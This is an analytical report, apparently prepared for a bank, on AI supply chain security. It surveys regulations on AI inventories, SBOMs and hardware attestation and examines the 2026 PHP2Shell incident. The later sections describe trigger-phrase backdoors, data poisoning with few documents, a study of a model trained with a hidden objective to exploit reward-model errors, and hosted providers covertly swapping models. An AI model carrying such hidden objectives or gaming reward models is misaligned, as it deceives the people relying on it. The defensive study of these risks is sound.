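The EU AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The bank's lawyers should take the dates from the current consolidated text rather than the 2024 version.

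### US defence contracts

Two sections of the US defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, deal with AI security. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) required the Secretary of Defense to put a department-wide AI security policy into effect within 180 days, by mid-June 2026. The policy must address model tampering, supply chain attacks and "model serialization attacks", which include malicious pickle files. The section also required a report to Congress by 31 August 2026 on the department's AI security, including what commercial "runtime capabilities" could do to defend AI systems. That term is broad enough to include attestation and many products unrelated to it.

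Unlike Section 1512, which binds the department, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) will reach contractors. It requires the department to write a security framework for the AI it acquires, then change its procurement rules so that companies developing, running, storing or hosting that AI must follow the framework. The protected items include source code, training data and model weights. The framework must cover counterfeit parts, poisoned data and tampering, and extend existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which many defence contractors already need.

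The section required a progress report to Congress within 180 days but set no deadline for the framework itself. Contractors have no new duty under the framework until the department changes its procurement rules. The secretary also has to weigh security against the harm of slowing AI development, so the eventual requirements could be lighter than the list of threats suggests.

The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* places counterfeit parts and data poisoning in section 1512, but they appear in section 1513 of the act, so summaries are worth checking against the enacted text.

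Neither section mentions an inventory, an SBOM or hardware attestation. A June 2026 proposal, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Bynum, 2026), is far more specific. It would amend the next defence bill to bar the department from buying goods or services that use AI unless the contractor supplied an "artificial intelligence functional bill of materials". The contractor would also have to deliver an updated version within 48 hours of a request.

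The proposed list is longer than the G7's in several areas:

- what each AI agent can read, write and execute
- the settings of servers that supply tools to agents
- the accounts, roles and credentials the system uses
- dependencies of dependencies
- who changed each component, when and why
- the processors, networks and cloud regions on which the AI runs

The amendment also calls for an "integrity reference", most naturally a hash, for every model and dataset. A department could compare these references with measurements from a contractor's servers, but the amendment does not require those measurements.

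Bynum's list would show buyers what an agent can do, information the G7 group left out. Its breadth is a problem because a contract for "goods or services that utilize artificial intelligence" could be for a missile guidance system or for an accounting firm that uses a chatbot. A full list of credentials, access paths and security controls would also be valuable to a spy. To limit that risk, the amendment calls for guidance on access controls, signing and central storage. The amendment would not be binding unless Congress enacts it.

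### The federal supplier attestation

Until January 2026, US government agencies had to obtain a signed form from software producers before using certain third-party software. In the form, written by CISA, producers declared that they followed secure development practices. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) recounts that the Trump administration withdrew an earlier instruction to make collecting the form part of the government's general procurement rules. Many in the industry took this as a sign that the form itself would be dropped.

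OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), a memorandum from the White House budget office, rescinded the common form secure software attestation requirement on 23 January and criticised it as "unproven and burdensome". Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes the change as a move from one rule for every agency to requirements that each agency designs.

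| Practice | What agencies must do now |
|---|---|
| Inventory of software and hardware | Keep a complete one |
| Supplier attestation form | Use it if they choose |
| SBOM | Ask for it in contracts if they choose |
| Policy for judging software and hardware security | Write one that fits their own risks |

The criticism has some merit. LiteLLM's maintainers could have signed such a form honestly in February 2026 and still published malware in March, because they didn't know that their security scanner would be compromised. But the form gave agencies a common set of answers and someone to hold responsible if an answer was false. A company that sells to ten agencies may now have to answer ten different sets of questions.

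OMB also complained that the old policy neglected insecure hardware. To address this, it points agencies to a framework for hardware bills of materials, but it does not ask for hardware attestation.

According to a footnote in the memorandum, if an agency wants SBOMs from a cloud platform, its contract should require one for the "runtime production environment". Such an SBOM comes closer to showing what is running and should include whatever the provider added during the build and deployment. But the provider still writes it, and no hardware signature connects it to a server.

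### A European standard for AI security

ETSI, a European standards body, published EN 304 223 in December 2025. The standard sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, and is based on a voluntary code that the UK government issued in January 2025. It applies to companies that develop or run AI systems or control their data.

All three groups must keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets and the dependencies between them. They must also be able to track versions and confirm that an asset is authentic. Developers who share parts of a model must publish hashes so that others can check the parts. Few of the legal rules are this specific about model files.

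EN 304 223 is voluntary, but a bank can make it binding on a supplier by putting it in a contract. This may be the standard's simplest use, because the bank would not have to write its own requirements.

### Power companies

Operators of large power grids in North America must follow cybersecurity standards called the CIP standards. These do not mention AI, but they apply to any software on the control systems they cover. Version 4 of CIP-010 requires the operator of an important control system to record a baseline of its operating system or firmware, installed applications, custom software, security patches and open network ports. Before changing the software, the operator must verify where the new version came from and that nobody has altered it, if the source offers a way to do so.

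For systems whose failure would do the most damage, the operator must also compare the system with its baseline at least once every 35 days and investigate unauthorised changes. Few of these rules combine an inventory with a check of the running system. But an intruder's program could still go unnoticed for five weeks, and the operator can use ordinary scanning software instead of hardware evidence.

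If a power company added a demand-forecasting model to one of these control systems, the baseline would have to include the inference server. It might not have to include the model's weights, because the required items are software, patches and ports. An operator following the purpose of the standard would also record a hash of the weights.

In the EU, the NIS2 directive requires energy companies and other essential services to manage their assets and the security of their supply chains. It leaves the details to national laws and further rules.

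### Where the rules mention hardware attestation

Inventories of some kind are common in these texts, but hardware attestation is rare. DORA, the White House memorandum and CIP-010 already require lists of assets or software, and section 524B requires an SBOM. None of them requires an AIBOM or a hash of a model's weights.

The clearest exception on attestation is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Its security chapter is for developers of the most capable models, and its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The chapter's measures for protecting unreleased weights include a registry of every device that stores them and the use of trusted execution environments that support attestation. Signatories can substitute other measures that achieve the same goal.

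The code therefore includes a form of both practices, but they are meant to stop thieves from copying a developer's weights. The bank is worried that somebody has replaced the weights it approved. The same hardware can help with both problems, but a developer could follow the code without giving its customers any evidence.

US defence is also a partial exception. In a 2014 instruction, the Department of Defense told its offices to buy computers with TPMs where its technical guides required them and suitable products existed. The instruction provides for the necessary chip, but it doesn't ensure that anyone checks the chip's measurements or that those measurements cover an AI model.

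Regulators have reasons not to require hardware attestation. They usually describe a result, such as protection against unauthorised changes, and let companies choose the technology. A requirement would make thousands of companies depend on a few chip makers, and the attacks of 2025 and 2026 showed that attackers can forge evidence from some of those makers' chips. Examiners can also read an inventory without special tools, but to judge attestation evidence they need reference values that many suppliers don't publish. These arguments are weaker against a narrow mandate, such as one for rented servers that hold patient records or control a power grid, than against a general one.

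The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13 | US banks, mainly above $30 billion | In effect, not enforceable | Model inventory, excluding generative and agentic AI |
| OCC examiner framework | National banks, through their examiners | In effect, sets no requirements | AI inventory, as an option |
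| DORA | EU financial companies | Binding | Asset inventory, record of software libraries and register of suppliers |
| Guideline E-23 | Federally regulated Canadian banks and insurers | From 1 May 2027 | Model inventory, including AI |
| UK model risk expectations | Banks that use their own capital models | In effect | Model inventory |
| Section 524B | Makers of internet-capable medical devices sold in the US | Binding for new applications | SBOM |
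| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products sold in the EU | SBOM duty from 11 December 2027 | SBOM of at least top-level dependencies |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Mainly providers of high-risk AI in the EU | Originally August 2026 and 2027, with later dates proposed | Technical documentation and cybersecurity |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable models | Voluntary | Registry of devices holding weights, and hardware attestation |
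| Sections 1512 and 1513 | US Department of Defense, later its contractors | Law, but contractor duties await procurement rules | AI security policy and framework |
| Bynum amendment | US defence contractors whose products or services use AI | Proposal | AIBOM |
| White House memorandum M-26-05 | US federal agencies | Binding | Software and hardware inventory; SBOM and supplier attestation optional |
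| ETSI EN 304 223 | AI developers, operators and data custodians | Voluntary | Asset inventory and hashes of shared model parts |
| CIP-010, version 4 | North American grid operators | Binding | Software baseline, with checks every 35 days for the most critical systems |

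## Are the two practices prerequisites for a secure AI supply chain?

The rules mostly call for inventories and leave hardware attestation optional. Some people who work on supply chain security go further and claim that a supply chain cannot be secure without one or both of these practices. A practice that reduces risk is necessary only if the bank could not get the same result another way. Even a necessary practice may not be sufficient, because the bank may still need other controls.

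The full argument has three steps:

1. The bank cannot tell whether a new flaw affects it unless it knows its components.
2. It cannot detect a substituted component unless it has a reference value.
3. It cannot show a supervisor that its controls worked unless it has evidence.

Friedman and Leiserson (2026) make the case for the first step in *Driving AI Transparency*, arguing that organisations will need AIBOMs to manage AI supply chain risk effectively. Allan Friedman led the US government's work on SBOMs, and he and Nick Leiserson are colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. They do not argue for hardware attestation, and they think methods for managing runtime risks are too immature to require everywhere. DigiCert (2026), which sells signing tools, comes closer to supporting the third step when it calls an unsigned SBOM "an assertion without proof".

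### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In 2024, researchers found several PHP bugs that nobody fixed because they did not seem exploitable (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*). In 2026, a team at the security company Calif used AI to turn such bugs into working attacks that could run code on a vulnerable server without a login.

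PHP released fixes on 21 October. Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) reports that technical details had already leaked. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) dates the first attempted attack to 17 October and reports that mass activity began shortly after the release. Most organisations therefore had hours, at best, between learning of the flaws and facing attacks.

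According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), people who ran servers spent that day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fixed package and how to tell that it had installed. An inventory shows whether a server uses PHP, and a reliable check of the running system shows whether the fixed package has installed.

The damage seems to have been limited. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily restricted access to their sites, and Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. Whittaker concludes that organisations largely averted a wave of mass hacks. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports that attackers compromised 24 firewalls, but this rests on one outlet's account. If that account is right, it shows why an inventory of dependencies matters,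 because few security teams would think to look for PHP in a firewall bought as a finished device.

A bank that updates all its software automatically can manage without a list for the software it controls, but it can't update PHP inside a supplier's device. The fixes of 21 October also covered only versions 8.2 to 8.5, and Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions. Server owners needed to know which version they were running to tell whether an ordinary update would help.

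The bank's engineers could instead search every server after the announcement. That would produce a hurried inventory, which would miss suppliers' products and servers that had already stopped. The first step of the argument therefore holds only in the modest sense that the bank has to know its components somehow, and an AIBOM is one way to record them. Friedman and Leiserson accept this in their interim proposal, which would let suppliers use code repositories or purchasing systems as long as they could answer questions about their products. An AIBOM is useful because a customer can search it without waiting for the supplier to reply.

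The inventory also has to include the right components. Anchore's *Black October 2026* argues that scanners miss components that do not appear in dependency manifests, the files where projects declare their packages. Anchore sells SBOM tools, but the point is sound. For example, a PHP website's manifest lists the packages its developers added, while PHP itself usually comes with the server or container.

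No inventory would have helped on 17 October, because almost nobody knew about the flaws then. But dated inventories could later show which servers had been exposed that day.

### Why don't SBOMs stop attacks?

The number of supply chain attacks across the industry can't show whether SBOMs succeed or fail, because few organisations use them fully. In DigiCert's 2026 survey, 11% of organisations provided SBOMs, and 17% of those always signed them, which comes to about 2% of the total. SecurityWeek therefore had weak evidence when it wrote in April 2026 that SBOMs and VEX statements "have failed". It cited attacks being more frequent than ever, five years after the US government began requiring SBOMs.

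Javier Martinez of the security company Sysdig published a more careful critique that September. Bisi (2026), in *You Built and Signed Your SBOM. Now What?*, summarises its four reasons why SBOMs fail to stop attacks:

- Signing and checking tools are hard to connect, so few people use them, and companies then have little reason to improve them.
- A supplier's SBOM may be wrong, so customers still have to run their own scans.
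- Researchers find new flaws every day, so a list of known flaws soon goes out of date.
- A trusted insider can add malicious code that no scanner recognises.

The first three describe poor practice, which organisations can improve. For example, software can compare a stored SBOM with newly published flaws every day without rescanning the product. Bisi agrees with Martinez and adds that many teams sign an SBOM and then leave it where nobody will look during an emergency.

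The fourth reason is that even an accurate inventory does not reveal undiscovered malicious code in the components it lists. In 2024 a trusted contributor added malicious code to XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. An accurate SBOM would have listed the malicious release under its correct name and version, with no sign of a problem. As with LiteLLM, it would have become useful only after someone discovered the code.

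Supporters of SBOMs mostly accept this. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says that an AIBOM is not enough by itself and recommends connecting it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. In RedMonk's *The BOM Explosion & Why PQC Stopped Being 10 Years Away* (2026), Friedman calls SBOMs "part of basic hygiene" and complains that people expect them to solve every problem. He also told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that only one asset management tool could read SBOM data. If he is right, most security teams would have to search their SBOMs separately from the systems they use every day.

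### Does detecting a substitution require hardware?

The second step is almost true by definition, because the bank can't know that a file differs from the approved version without a record of that version. The bank may still notice an attack by its effects, as the LiteLLM user did when their computer froze. But the server could run normally with altered weights, and then only comparing them with the record would reveal the change.

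This step shows that the bank needs reference values, but not that it needs hardware attestation, because an uncompromised machine can hash a file and compare the result with a list. Hardware attestation becomes necessary when the person who might replace the file could also control the machine that checks it, as with the bank's rented server. A hospital that runs a model on its own computer, trusts its administrators and reinstalls the software every night from a protected copy needs it much less.

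Even with hardware, a match shows only that the file is the one the bank recorded. *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) recommends signatures and build records for checking that the bank recorded the right file.

### Controls that work without a list

Some controls reduce the harm from unlisted components. If the loan summariser's server can connect only to the loan database, the key service and the text-recognition company, a malicious package could read a password but not send it directly to the attacker. This restriction should have stopped the malware in LiteLLM in March from sending credentials out of such a server, even if nobody at the bank knew that LiteLLM was installed.

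The bank can also isolate the summariser from its other systems and give each program only the access it needs (least privilege). A package that can read one folder of loan files can do less damage than one that can read the whole database.

A bank with strict network limits and a rough inventory may well lose less data than one with a perfect AI bill of materials (AIBOM) and an open network. This is a serious objection to calling either practice a prerequisite, at least for preventing theft.

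These limits do less to protect the summaries themselves. If an intruder alters the weights so that the model leaves out past defaults, the misleading summaries reach loan officers through a connection that the bank has to keep open. The bank also can't use network limits to find out which customers' files a faulty package handled. The engineers who write the network rules have to know which outside services each system uses, so they need part of an inventory anyway.

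### What a correct hash cannot show

Suppose somebody trained the bank's open-weight model to describe an applicant's finances favourably whenever a certain phrase appears in a loan file, and the developer then published and signed the model in good faith. The hash matches, the signature is valid and the server attests to the approved weights, because the hidden behaviour, often called a backdoor, was already in the weights when the bank approved them.

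Planting a backdoor in a model may take little data. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant one in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model needed no more documents than the smallest, although it was trained on more than 20 times as much data. This simple backdoor made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and a subtler one might need more documents.

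Finding hidden behaviour is harder, but researchers have had some success. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model learned habits that these programs supposedly favoured, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. Four teams then tried to find the objective without being told what it was. The three with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not.

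This was one model, and the investigators knew it was the subject of an exercise. A bank has no such warning and many more models to check. For a downloaded model, it usually has the weights but not the training data, so it would have less information than the three successful teams.

The experiment does suggest a use for the dataset section of an AIBOM. Investigators could use its record of where the training data came from to identify which data to obtain and examine, although the record itself won't reveal a backdoor. Attestation can confirm that the server loaded the same model the investigators tested, so that their result applies to the live service, but it can't help them find the backdoor.

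### When another company runs the model

If the bank pays another company to run a model, the bank has no weights to hash. Its AIBOM also won't reveal a change that the provider doesn't disclose, such as a switch to a quantized copy to save money.

The bank can try to detect a change from the answers alone. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) describes a statistical test for open-weight models that other companies host. The customer runs the published weights on a trusted machine, sends the same prompts to the hosted service, and tests whether the two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same model. A model can answer the same prompt in many ways, so the test uses several answers for each prompt.

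With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test's median detection rate was 77.4% across the changes tried. In the summer of 2024, 11 of the 31 commercial services tested, which offered four of Meta's Llama models, gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. A difference does not prove dishonesty, because some of these providers may have quantized the model openly or used different software.

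A bank could repeat the test each week with new answers. Two independent tests would both miss a typical change about 5% of the time. If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the bank would investigate two or three false alarms a year.

A provider that tried to avoid detection would be harder to catch. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that tests relying only on text could not reliably distinguish a model from its quantized copy, and that a provider could hide a substitution by sending only some requests to the cheaper model. Comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to each word works better, but many services do not reveal them. The researchers suggest trusted execution environments as a more reliable solution.

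If a model's weights are secret, the bank has no trusted copy to compare it with. The bank can instead run a fixed set of old loan files through the service every week and compare the summaries with those from the day it approved the model. This would catch a large change in quality, which may be what the bank cares about most, but it would not identify the cause. The bank can also ask for a contract that requires notice of any change to the model.

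Attestation comes closest to being necessary here, because no other method gives the customer direct evidence of which weights produced an answer. But the customer can't add it alone, because the provider has to run the model on suitable hardware, measure the weights and publish or share a hash.

### What counts as evidence for a supervisor?

The third step is true of evidence in general, but it doesn't establish that the evidence has to come from hardware. Supervisors already rely on change records, test results, audits and staff interviews. The advantage of hardware evidence is that the bank's own employees can't easily rewrite it, though attackers have forged it on some chips.

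Written assurances can be much weaker. The US defence act for 2023 restricts government contractors' use of chips from three Chinese companies. Friedman told Open Source Security that compliance currently looks like a "pinky swear" and that nobody yet knows how to check it fully.

For most of the bank's systems, a supervisor would probably be satisfied if an auditor could inspect the approval records and check a sample of servers against them. Attestation adds more when the bank has a motive to hide a change, or when the supervisor wants to know what ran on every server for a whole year.

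### Who pays and who benefits?

A supplier pays to compile an AIBOM, while its customers get much of the benefit. The supplier can also trace its own flaws faster, but this has not been enough to end the market stalemate that Friedman described in 2020. Josh Bressers, who hosts Open Source Security and works for Anchore, described an aircraft manufacturer whose suppliers refused to provide SBOMs. He attributed this to contracts that did not require them.

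Suppliers have several reasons to resist disclosure. Friedman and Leiserson note that many of the largest commercial model developers treat their training data and model lineage as trade secrets. Customers are therefore least likely to get this information for the most widely used models. The memo proposes that suppliers mark such gaps as "known unknowns".

Suppliers also fear that an SBOM's list of components would help attackers find weaknesses. According to Tech Transforms, a podcast on government technology, Friedman replied that suppliers can share SBOMs privately and that skilled attackers can analyse software without one. The second reply is convincing for a product that anyone can buy and take apart, but weaker for a hosted AI service, where attackers have no copy of the software and a leaked SBOM could reveal a vulnerable package.

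A third concern is that suppliers will have to prepare the same information many times if every customer asks for a different kind of AIBOM. Friedman and Leiserson expect the industry would then fight the requirements altogether. They therefore want a group of suppliers, customers and other experts to agree on a short list of fields while governments commit to a timetable for requiring it. Their suggested legislation allows 540 days to define the fields and another 180 to change procurement rules, or about two years in total. They advise against writing a long list into law, as the Bynum amendment would.

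In the meantime, suppliers would have to keep an internal inventory and answer questions about it. The memo acknowledges that this relies on suppliers' own statements and that vague requirements would give them little reason to keep good records. Laws against false claims and checks by outside certifiers could help.

Friedman has promoted SBOMs for more than a decade and advises Spice Labs, the company that sponsored the RedMonk interview, so he is not a neutral judge of their value. He still acknowledges the lack of demand. He told Open Source Security that people pay for risk management, compliance and security, to which SBOMs contribute, and that organisations do not use the data well enough. In November, *Software Transparency Is Changing* (Schleifer, 2026) introduced an interview with him about what organisations should do with SBOM data once they have it. A supplier has little reason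 to pay for an accurate SBOM if its customers do not use it.

Attestation has a different incentive problem. Chip makers and cloud companies have a reason to offer it because they can charge for the hardware. A company that hosts models gains little from proving which weights it runs unless customers will pay more for the proof. It also loses the freedom to quietly make changes that save money.

### Necessary, useful or sufficient?

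Whether the two practices are prerequisites depends on what the bank is trying to do. In this table, an "inventory" is any reliable record of components and their reference values, whatever its format.

| Task | Inventory | Hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether a known flaw affects the bank | Necessary | Useful for tracing which servers ran the component |
| Detect a changed file on a machine the bank trusts | Necessary | Useful |
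| Detect a changed file on a machine whose operator may lie | Necessary | Necessary, unless the bank moves the work to a machine it trusts |
| Verify which weights a hosted service used | Necessary, and the provider has to supply the hash | Necessary for direct evidence |
| Show a supervisor that controls worked | Necessary | Useful |
| Find a backdoor in approved weights | Useful if it identifies the training data | Little help |
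| Limit theft by a malicious package that the bank approved | Useful for the clean-up | Little help |

Neither practice is sufficient for any of these tasks. Even the first task also requires somebody to disclose the flaw and somebody at the bank to search the list. Almost any organisation that runs AI in critical workloads has good reason to keep an inventory, but the reasons for using attestation apply mainly to organisations that depend on machines they do not control.
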